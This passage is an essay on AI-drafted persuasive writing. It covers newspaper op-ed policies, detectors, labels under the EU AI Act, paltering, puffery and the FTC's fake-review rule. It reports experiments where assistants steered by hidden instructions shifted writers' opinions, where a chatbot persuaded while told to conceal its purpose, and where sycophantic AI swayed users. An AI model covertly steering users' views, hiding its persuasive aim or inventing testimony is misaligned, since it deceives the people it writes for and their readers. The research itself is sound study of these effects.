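Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would follow the *Journal*. None of those who responded would (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside writers use AI for research but doesn't accept generated text. *USA Today* allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. The *Chicago Tribune* wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans".

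Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* thought it would be hard to justify a complete ban that stopped ordinary contributors from polishing their own writing with AI, when newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and officials. She still wouldn't accept an argument or a draft that an AI had generated. Kennedy would treat the executives more strictly, and have papers disclose the use of a ghostwriter as well as an AI.

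The resident's op-ed would break most of these rules, but her editor might never find out. The *Denver Post* screens submissions with a detector, but its editorial pages editor is certain it has unknowingly published AI-written material. Detectors can also mistake a person's own writing for AI's.

The *New York Times* has faced this uncertainty since November 25, 2026, when it published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. In May the paper had forbidden contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. Readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram that attributed over 70 percent of the essay to AI. Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*

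Alpert denies using AI to write this or any of his other articles. "I wrote the article myself," he told Dupré. He said he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions, and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. Pangram rated his essays from the 2010s as entirely human, and he can't explain the difference except to say that his writing has changed a good deal. Third-party testers have found Pangram the most accurate of the leading detectors, but it can produce false positives, and nobody has shown that his denial is false.

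The accusation is only about who wrote the sentences. Alpert says that the ideas are his own and draw on his clinical experience, and he has answered questions about the essay in public. An editor can talk to contributors and learn a lot about whether they hold a view and have checked their facts, but she has no comparable way to find out who wrote a sentence.

### Whose view it was before the draft

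Unlike Druckenmiller, most people who sign op-eds have no public record of holding the opinion they sign. Experiments suggest that a writing assistant can supply the opinion along with the words.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions steering it to either praise or criticize social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a steered assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to say in a survey afterward that they held the opinion themselves.

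Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, published a follow-up with his team in March 2026. It had more than 2,500 participants and used more divisive questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. On a five-point scale, people who saw a biased AI's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who got AI suggestions thought they were "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't stop it from persuading people.

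In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by having 19 people write with a similar assistant, replaying each session to its writer, and asking what the writer had been thinking. They also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many writers read the suggestion on the screen and decided whether they agreed with it, instead of working out what they thought about social media. One had planned to write more about the benefits but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". The median participant with an assistant took only 28 words of a 112-word post from it, but the suggestions also influenced which topics people chose when typing their own words.

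These writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything. An executive with final approval over a ghostwritten op-ed can do the same. But people approve many things they would never have said unprompted, so approval is fairly weak evidence that a signer held the view beforehand.

The experiments don't cast much doubt on the resident's conclusion, since she wanted the cap before she opened the assistant and asked for that side, but they do raise a question about her reasons. Perhaps she wants the cap because a new tower would block her view, and the argument about bonds between neighbors came from the draft. She can honestly sign that argument if she read it and found it convincing. But if she merely saw that it wasn't wrong and might work on other people, the tenant is reading an argument that didn't persuade her.

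All of this concerns suggestions that appear as people type, from models much weaker than today's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the resident's situation. In that study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI however they liked. Among those who had it generate much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the group without AI. These writers felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. But they had chosen to rely on the AI, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

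Abdulhai and colleagues also had AI models edit student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student wrote that America might not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A student who signed that version without rereading it would have endorsed the opposite of what they thought.

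### What a signature transfers

When the resident signs the op-ed, the claim that the city should cap its buildings becomes hers. She is responsible for defending it, and she takes the blame for mistakes she could have caught.

A person who signs an AI's draft can take responsibility only for what she is in a position to know. Suppose a woman selling a herbal sleep remedy doesn't know that it mixes badly with a common medicine, but the assistant would mention this to anyone who asked whether the remedy was safe. If the assistant writes her page about the remedy without telling her, she can't decide whether to include a warning, and her approval doesn't cover the omission. The assistant should at least tell her. It should also tell her which figures in the draft it can't support, since she may not realize that they need checking.

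The shop owner knows that her letter leaves out the customers who come by bus, so she is responsible for the omission. The assistant is also responsible because it left them out at her request, just as the accountant was still responsible after the director signed. Whether the omission wrongs the official depends on what he will believe when he reads the letter and whether he can tell what sort of letter it is.

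## What readers can tell from genre, byline and label

The transport official can probably tell that the shop owner's letter is one-sided. She gives an address on the street, signs her name, and asks him to keep the parking outside her door. These details are *notice*, meaning anything from which a reader can tell that a text argues one side. Notice can come from a text's genre, the place where it appears, its byline or a label. It doesn't mean the writer has anyone's permission, but it lets readers allow for what the writer may have left out.

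### Which texts give the most notice

Readers can tell the most from the sales page for the sleep remedy. It is on the seller's website, next to a button to buy the product, so every visitor knows who profits. The shop owner's letter is the next most informative. The official can see which side she is on and guess why, but he can't tell that she knows how many of her customers come by bus.

The tenant can learn less from the op-ed. He can tell from the opinion page and the headline that it takes a side, but he doesn't recognize the name in the byline, so he can't tell whether the writer has a view to protect. He also can't tell whether she considered rents and dismissed the problem, never thought of it, or wanted it left out. Readers can learn even less from the blender review. Five stars show that the buyer is pleased, but plenty of pleased buyers have nothing to complain about, so a glowing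 review is only a weak sign that somebody has hidden a fault.

Suppose the company that makes the blender asks an assistant for an article called "Three Blenders Compared", written in the tone of a consumer magazine, with its own model in first place. It then posts the article on a website whose name doesn't mention the company. The article includes a table of features, some praise for a rival's jug and an admission that the winner is a little heavy. Advertisers call material that imitates the articles around it *native advertising*. This article gives readers the least notice of the five. Shoppers expect a comparison to come from someone who tried all three blenders and had no stake in the outcome, so the genre misleads them.

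### What four good results are worth

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much notice can matter. Suppose half of all blenders are good and half are bad, and a laboratory runs ten tests on each. Each test independently comes out favorable with probability 0.7 for a good blender and 0.4 for a bad one. The comparison article reports only four results for the company's blender, all favorable.

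A trusting reader takes the four results for a random sample. A favorable result is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 times as likely from a good blender as from a bad one. She starts at even odds and multiplies by 1.75 for each result:

1.75⁴ ≈ 9.38, which gives a probability of 9.38 ÷ 10.38 ≈ 90% that the blender is good.

A wary reader knows that the company picked four favorable results from ten tests, but not how many favorable results it had. It could have written the same article about any blender with at least four. The chance of three or fewer is 0.011 for a good blender and 0.382 for a bad one, so the chance of at least four is 0.989 and 0.618:

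0.989 ÷ 0.618 ≈ 1.60, which gives 1.60 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 62%.

A reader who knows that the company shows every favorable result it has can work out that the other six tests went badly. An unfavorable result is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 times as likely from a good blender as from a bad one:

1.75⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 9.38 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.147, which gives 0.147 ÷ 1.147 ≈ 13%.

The wary reader's 62% is correct on average. If the company wrote such an article about every blender with four good results to show, 62% of those blenders would be good. The trusting reader is overconfident, and notice would correct that. But this blender failed six tests. An article that listed all ten results would have put both readers at 13%, whereas notice alone leaves them thinking the blender is probably good. The encyclopedia entry on the painkiller had the same problem.

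How much readers should discount also depends on how much the writer had to choose from. If the laboratory had run only five tests, four results picked from them would still justify 86%. If it had run twenty, the four would justify barely more than 50%, because almost any blender gets four favorable results out of twenty.

The tenant does not know how many considerations bear on building heights. An assistant can find several respectable arguments for either side of most local disputes, so having four is hardly evidence that the resident is right. The tenant can judge for himself whether each argument is good, which he could not do with test results. But how much a good argument for the cap should persuade him still depends on what can be said against it.

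Readers often don't know whether anyone picked the results. Suppose a shopper sees four favorable tests and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company picked them, and that otherwise they are a random sample. She should be 79% confident that the blender is good. If she thinks there is an even chance that the company picked them, she should be 66% confident. Even a small suspicion matters because a company that picks can nearly always produce four favorable results, while four random tests of a good blender are all favorable only 24% of the time. Uniformly favorable results are therefore some evidence of picking. The company weakens that evidence by admitting in its article that the winner is heavy.

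### Why hiding things shouldn't work

In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a model in which sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news. Suppose shoppers assume that any test the company doesn't mention went badly. A company with seven favorable results will report them all, because that gets shoppers to 86%, while reporting six gets them only to 64%. The same reasoning holds for any number of favorable results. Shoppers can then work out the whole record from the favorable part, and they learn as much from the one-sided article as they would from a candid one.

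Readers needn't start out this suspicious. If they treat every silent company as average, the best ones will speak up to set themselves apart. Those still silent are then worse on average, so the best of them speak up too, and this continues until only the worst have nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this *unraveling*.

It needs some strong assumptions:

- The writer has the information, and readers know that the writer has it.
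- The writer can leave results out but can't fake them.
- Disclosing a result costs nothing.
- Readers know which way the writer wants to push them, and what there was to disclose.
- Readers take silence as bad news, and writers expect them to.

The sales page comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least for visitors who know which facts to look for. Someone who knows that herbal remedies can interact with medicines can take it as a bad sign if the page leaves this out. The comparison article doesn't meet the conditions because shoppers don't know that anyone wants to influence their choice.

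The tenant can't infer much from what the op-ed leaves out, mainly because the tenant doesn't know what the resident who wrote it knows. When an article on building heights doesn't mention rents, its author may be hiding the problem or may never have thought of it. If enough authors haven't thought of it, the tenant can't treat silence as an admission, and an author who is hiding the problem won't be noticed. Limited space has the same effect, because a seven-hundred-word op-ed has to leave most things out and one more omission doesn't stand out.

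### How skeptical readers are in practice

Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that readers take silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could choose whether to reveal information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions. Because receivers were too trusting, hiding bad news was a sensible policy for senders, contrary to Milgrom's result.

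Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, told people exactly how a computer would select what they saw, which ruled out the explanation that receivers didn't realize how selective senders would be. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and earned more for being accurate. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach three, and hid the rest. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

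It isn't hard to allow for the hidden numbers. If a participant guessed "above", each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so 70 on average. In one round, a participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" was then shown 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The four visible numbers total 520 and average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an estimated average of (520 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110 for all six.

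A control group of 38 people saw the same numbers with the two 70s filled in, and their median answer was 110. The 74 people who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves had a median answer of 120, halfway between 110 and the answer of someone who ignored the hidden numbers.

Participants varied a good deal around the halfway figure. Enke identified the rule that best matched each participant's answers, and for 60% of them it was either the correct calculation or a plain average of the numbers on the screen. Most of the others fell in between or made scattered errors. Participants neglected the hidden numbers more in complicated versions of the task, even when those numbers were equally easy to infer, which suggests that people who are busy with what they can see have less attention left for what is missing. When a message on the screen reminded 72 other participants to think about the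 numbers they didn't see, neglect fell by about half. Enke concludes that many people hadn't thought of the missing numbers.

Enke's experiment used abstract numbers and a computer that had no motive to mislead, and people may be more suspicious of a company selling blenders. But senders in the game that Jin and colleagues ran did have a motive to mislead, and many receivers still trusted them too much. Enke's participants also knew exactly what the computer would hide from them, which is far better notice than the tenant or the shoppers get.

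The two experiments differ on whether people learn from feedback. Jin and colleagues found excessive trust where people lacked repeated feedback, while Enke gave participants the right answers after each of three practice rounds and saw no improvement. Perhaps three rounds weren't enough. Either way, the tenant gets no feedback, because nobody tells him what the op-ed left out.

So many real shoppers will be less wary than the reader in the blender example, and will end up nearer 90% than 62% even when they could have known that someone picked the results. But the reminder in Enke's study is encouraging, because a publisher could print something similar above an article.

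### Two facts a label could disclose

The tenant could learn from a label that an AI wrote the op-ed, or that the writer, human or AI, set out to argue only one side. Neither fact implies the other. An assistant will write a balanced summary of the dispute if asked, and people wrote one-sided op-eds long before AI. Most labeling proposals concern AI authorship, but to judge how far to trust the case for the cap, the tenant mainly needs to know whether the writer set out to argue only one side.

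Labels that say who wrote a message seem to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

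Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved almost exactly as far as those who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

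The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so that the labels would have a good chance of making a difference. But calling the model an "expert" may have made its authorship sound like a recommendation, and GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and logic, which may persuade equally well whoever supplies them. A label might weaken a moving personal story more.

Some earlier studies found that AI labels lower people's opinion of a text or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as an AI's than when the same arguments were attributed to a human. In another, people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. These results are consistent with each other if labels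 change people's opinion of a text more than its influence on them. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political material don't necessarily match how much it persuades them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026) compares both kinds of disclosure. In the study, 1,500 adults in the UK chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a prominent card and a banner stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

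Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. When people could also read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These people argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative, but didn't become noticeably angrier.

In that experiment, 98 to 99% of every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. This can't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues, because only 31% of their participants without a label thought an AI had written the message. The label was new information for most readers, and it still made no difference. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that knowing a persuasive text came from an AI doesn't protect people from it.

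A line disclosing the op-ed's framing might read, "An AI drafted this article after the author asked for the strongest case for the cap and nothing from the other side." It would probably affect the tenant less than people in the experiment, because he already knows that op-eds argue for something. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2017 study by Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa on sponsored Facebook posts to support the point that disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals an intention they didn't know about, and adds little when the intention is obvious. By that reasoning, disclosing the framing would affect readers of the sales page least and readers of the comparison article most.

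Disclosing the framing wouldn't eliminate persuasion, and it shouldn't. The wary reader in the blender example still has reason to move from 50% to 62%, because four good results are some evidence even if someone picked them.

The card disclosed the campaign's aim, method and concealment all at once, so the finding may mainly reflect people's reaction to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. Readers might also stop noticing such cards after seeing a few hundred of them.

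Warnings about bias don't always work either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that agreed too readily with its users. A plain AI label did not change how people saw the system. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy made people trust it slightly less and think it less objective, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. This may be because a general warning leaves people to work out which parts of an answer to doubt, while the card in the campaign experiment told them which position the chatbot would push. People may also find it harder to resist an AI that agrees with them.

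*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or because they had to. In the campaign experiment, participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, but the AI label alone had neither effect.

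Milgrom's model assumes that disclosure carries no penalty of its own. That assumption fails if the resident would lose her neighbors' trust by admitting that an AI drafted her article. She would then have a reason to keep quiet even if the article is fair, so the tenant can't conclude much from her silence. Mandatory labels would partly solve this, because a missing label would be some evidence that no AI drafted the article.

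### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has required such labels since August 2, 2026, but only for AI authorship and only on some texts. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to *deployers*, the people and organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. According to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*, they must disclose that an AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

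Text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" is exempt if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, and at a minimum check its facts. Correcting spelling or giving cursory approval isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The public must also be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

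These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Newspapers probably won't have to change much to qualify. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June, lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

The Act also requires AI developers to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce, and developers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that labels under Article 50(4) have no such grace period. Texts published before August 2 don't need a label, but a text that an AI wrote in July needs one if a website published it in September. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3%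 of a company's worldwide turnover.

If the five texts appeared in the EU, few of them would clearly need a label. The man reviewing his blender is acting in a private capacity, so he isn't a deployer. The shop owner's letter is private correspondence, which doesn't count as published. Ordinary advertising copy doesn't count as informing the public, but the Commission doesn't extend this exemption to copy that makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. The page for the sleep remedy probably needs a label, unless somebody who knows about such remedies checks it and the seller takes responsibility for publishing it.

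The comparison article might need a label stating that an AI wrote it if it discusses safety. But shoppers wouldn't learn from that label that the manufacturer had ordered the article. Article 50(4) doesn't require the company to disclose this, though laws against misleading advertising may.

### What the exception leaves the tenant knowing

The resident's op-ed is about local politics, which is a matter of public interest. But if she wrote it as a private citizen, she isn't a deployer. The newspaper isn't one either if it only prints what she sends, because it had no authority over how she used the AI. In that case, neither has to label the article, even without the exception.

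The exception matters when someone writes as part of their job. If a press officer for a homeowners' association uses an AI to write the same op-ed, the association is a deployer. The article then needs a label unless the newspaper's editor reviews its substance, checks the facts and takes responsibility for it.

The tenant sees an article with no label in either case, just as he would if someone had written every word by hand, so he can't tell from the missing label who wrote it. He can find out who is legally responsible for the newspaper. If he knows the law well, he can also infer that an editor should have checked the facts if a professional used AI.

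That check may well help the reader more than the label it replaces. An editor who catches an invented figure for lost sunlight protects him from a false belief, while the experiments suggest that an "AI-generated" label would have left him just as persuaded. But checking the facts in an article doesn't reveal the facts it leaves out. If the press officer had told the assistant not to mention rents, the editor could verify every sentence without learning of it. Some newspapers' policies would exclude the draft, but because of who wrote it, not because it was one-sided.

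Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising are a better model for persuasive AI than a label about authorship. Those rules require advertisements to be recognizable as such and to name their sponsors. Under similar rules, the newspaper would print who asked for the op-ed and what they asked for. The editor would have to ask the author for this information, because the text she receives doesn't include the instruction to leave out the other side.

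## Where one-sided writing becomes deception

A note saying that the resident asked for only one side would help the tenant allow for what her op-ed leaves out. But he still couldn't tell which sentence to doubt if the assistant had made up a sunlight figure, so such a note can excuse omissions but not made-up facts.

### Four ways to sell a blender

Suppose a company makes a blender whose motor cuts out after three minutes of continuous use. It asks an assistant to write a sales page for the blender.

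The assistant could just choose what to emphasize. The page would describe the quiet motor, the glass jug and the blades that come out for washing, without mentioning how long the motor runs.

It could also *palter*, which means misleading someone with true statements. Under the question "Does the motor overheat?", the page might say that the motor was still cool after a full minute at top speed in the company's tests. This is true, but most shoppers will take it as a no.

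Or the page could make a false statement, such as "The motor never cuts out."

Finally, the assistant could write, "I make soup in mine every night and it has never cut out on me," and sign it "Dana, Ohio," though Dana does not exist. This is *invented testimony*, a first-person report of an experience that nobody had.

A shopper who reads only about the blender's strengths doesn't know how long the motor runs, but she can notice the gap and ask. Paltering seems to answer her question, so she stops asking and leaves with a false belief. She might catch the deception if she wonders why the test lasted only a minute. Careful reading won't protect her from a plain falsehood, though she may distrust a company's praise for its own product and look for somebody with nothing to sell. Invented testimony defeats that precaution too, because Dana seems to have nothing to sell.

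The shopper has fewer ways to protect herself at each step. The harm doesn't always increase with each step, since lying about the color of a child's car seat is less serious than misleading her with true statements about its crash tests.

Shoppers expect a sales page to emphasize strengths, so they usually know it is one-sided without being told. That isn't enough when they depend on the page for a fact such as a dangerous drug interaction. A warning that the page is one-sided might make a shopper reread the answer about overheating, but only stating the three-minute limit is sure to correct her mistake. A page that states the limit clearly no longer misleads her with true statements. A footer notice that some claims may be false wouldn't excuse "The motor never cuts out", because shoppers wouldn't know which claims to ignore.

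Giving readers notice can excuse false words if it stops the words from being a claim. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law on deceptive advertising, explain in guidance for businesses that actors in an obviously fictional commercial aren't giving testimonials. Dana could praise the blender in a cartoon, but then nobody would count her soup as evidence about the motor.

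### How people judge a misleading truth

People are more willing to mislead others with true statements, which is called paltering, than to lie, but those they mislead see little difference between the two. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports bargaining experiments on this and opens with President Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The statement was true because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

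In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, some participants could either admit the problems or deny them. Others could admit them or palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Of those who could palter, 71% did, while 55% of those who could lie did so, even though lying paid better. It gave an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, compared with 60% for paltering and 30% for admitting the problems.

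Another experiment tested how well paltering works. Eighty students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer secretly working with the researchers. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land worth much more than it would be for housing. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying something like "We have only ever developed residential property before."

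| What the buyer did | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true sentence misled sellers about as well as the lie. Once sellers learned the buyer's real plans, they rated truthful buyers 6.0 for honesty on a seven-point scale, palterers (buyers who misled them with the true sentence) 3.0, and liars 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars was too small to be statistically reliable.

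People who palter judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In a version of the land sale that 98 pairs carried out by online chat, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of seven, while the sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues think that palterers attend to whether their words were true, while the people they mislead attend to the impression those words gave. Palterers thought worse of themselves when the other person had asked a direct question. In an experiment with 255 people, those who imagined giving a misleading answer to a question about a car's engine rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of seven, compared with 3.4 among those who imagined volunteering the same statement.

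The paper also includes a survey of 184 executives, about half of whom admitted paltering in at least some of their negotiations. This result needs more caution than the others. Researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who handled their data, three of the other four authors state that she helped collect data only for this survey, and the fourth doesn't know (*Living #49*).

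These experiments suggest that checking whether every sentence is true is a poor way to tell whether a draft misleads. A user who does this is judging the draft as a palterer would. It is better to ask what the reader will believe at the end, and whether the user or the assistant knows that belief is false. The experiments all concerned bargaining, and an op-ed reader has less money at stake and may mind being misled less. But the participants minded because they discovered the truth, which the tenant may never do.

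### Sales copy: puffery and proof

Someone selling an herbal sleep remedy can promise "the best night's sleep of your life". Lawyers call this *puffery*, praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. American law generally allows puffery because nobody can test it and few people believe it.

Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact once the company ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough to Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim influenced buyers. Similarly, "the best night's sleep of your life" would stop being puffery if it appeared above a chart comparing the remedy with other sleep aids.

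Under a 1984 FTC policy, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. For claims about health, the agency generally expects sound scientific evidence. A seller who writes without such evidence that the remedy helps people fall asleep twenty minutes faster breaks this rule, even if a later trial confirms the claim.

An AI assistant can easily add a claim that the seller never made. If she asks for persuasive copy and the draft includes "clinically shown to work", she has to prove that claim and may have no study to support it. The assistant should leave out such claims unless she supplies the evidence.

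American advertising law also covers paltering, because it applies to the overall impression an advertisement gives, including what it implies and leaves out. For example, a page may truthfully say that a herbal remedy is "made from plants that people have used for centuries." If the page doesn't mention that the remedy interacts with a common medicine, the claim suggests that the remedy is safe to take with anything.

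### When an op-ed hides a decisive objection

Leaving out an objection misleads the tenant when the objection contradicts something the op-ed claims or takes for granted. Suppose the state has just passed a law forbidding cities to limit buildings to three stories. An article urging the council to adopt the cap implies that the council can adopt it. If the resident knows about the law and leaves it out, she misleads her neighbors about the choice they face, even if every sentence in her article is true.

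The effect on rents is different, because someone can accept that the cap would raise rents and still support it for the sake of sunlight and quiet streets. An article that argues from sunlight and doesn't mention rents gives the tenant an incomplete case, which is what he expects from an opinion page. But suppose the resident argues that the cap would keep the neighborhood affordable, while knowing of a city study that predicts the opposite. The study contradicts her reason, so she has to answer it or find another reason.

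She could also mislead readers with a true statement. If rents in a nearby town fell because its largest employer closed, she could write only that they fell in the year after the town adopted a similar cap, which would falsely suggest that the cap lowered them.

One objection to this test is that committed people rarely think any counterargument is decisive. So it helps to start with what the article claims, because a writer can check whether a fact contradicts her own sentence without deciding who is right about the cap. The test won't settle every case, since people also disagree about what an article implies.

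The shop owner's letter is a closer case. If she writes that her customers need somewhere to park, the official will assume that nearly all of them drive, though she knows that half come by bus. If she writes that the lane would be hard on "customers who come by car", she makes her point without suggesting that they all do. The official may then write back to ask how many drive. She was free to leave the number out of her first letter, but dodging his question would be the kind of paltering that even people who palter judge most harshly.

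### Why invented experience is different

The tenant can judge an argument about neighborly bonds regardless of who came up with it, but "mine still works after a year" is useful to a shopper only if somebody has used the blender for a year. An assistant can't supply that experience, though it can put an owner's into words.

The four favorable tests from earlier still gave a wary reader weak evidence that the blender was good, because some bad blenders couldn't have produced four favorable results. But a company can invent four happy customers for any blender, so a reader who knew the company invented them would learn nothing about the blender.

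Invented reviews also make real ones less useful. Suppose 70% of real buyers praise a good blender and 40% praise a bad one. A favorable review is then 1.75 times as likely for a good blender as for a bad one, just as a favorable test was. If sellers invent half of all reviews and make them all favorable, 85% of the good blender's reviews and 70% of the bad one's are favorable, and the ratio falls to about 1.21. An honest buyer's praise is then much weaker evidence for shoppers who can't tell which reviews are real.

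Other texts can contain invented testimony too. The resident's op-ed would if it described her walking her children to school in the shadow of a new tower when she had no children. So would the shop owner's letter if it quoted an elderly customer whom the assistant had made up. Readers take such details as firsthand reports, even if the people who add them think of them as decoration.

The man who reviewed his blender described a real experience and meant his five stars. But his review misleads readers, because giving five stars without mentioning the motor suggests that the motor works properly.

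### The American rule on fake reviews

Since October 21, 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews and testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. Businesses also may not buy reviews they should know are false, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for notifying companies that staff suspect of breaking the rule, gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation.

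The rule concerns experience, meaning what happened when someone used the product. A reviewer who claims to love a blender he merely tolerates has misstated his opinion, which the rule doesn't cover. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that the agency added the word "materially" after trade associations objected that an earlier version would ban satirical reviews. The agency also wanted to leave room for virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that advertise products.

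Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they say or leave out, so the man with the blender hasn't broken this rule. Dana would get the blender company into trouble. The company might also get into trouble if it had an assistant draft a testimonial for a real customer to sign, since FTC staff advise businesses not to supply such text unless they have a reasonable basis for thinking it matches the customer's experience.

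The rule also covers "Three Blenders Compared", which a manufacturer published on a website that didn't mention the company. A business may not falsely claim that a site it controls offers independent reviews of products that include its own. The warning letter cites a 2017 case against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent rating sites.

### Rytr and the maker of the tool

The FTC has also tried to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for fake reviews. Rytr, an AI writing service, offered to write testimonials and reviews, among many other things. In a complaint published in September 2024, the agency alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews from very little input, often with "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands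 of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

The complaint alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was unfair in itself because it was likely to cause substantial harm and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

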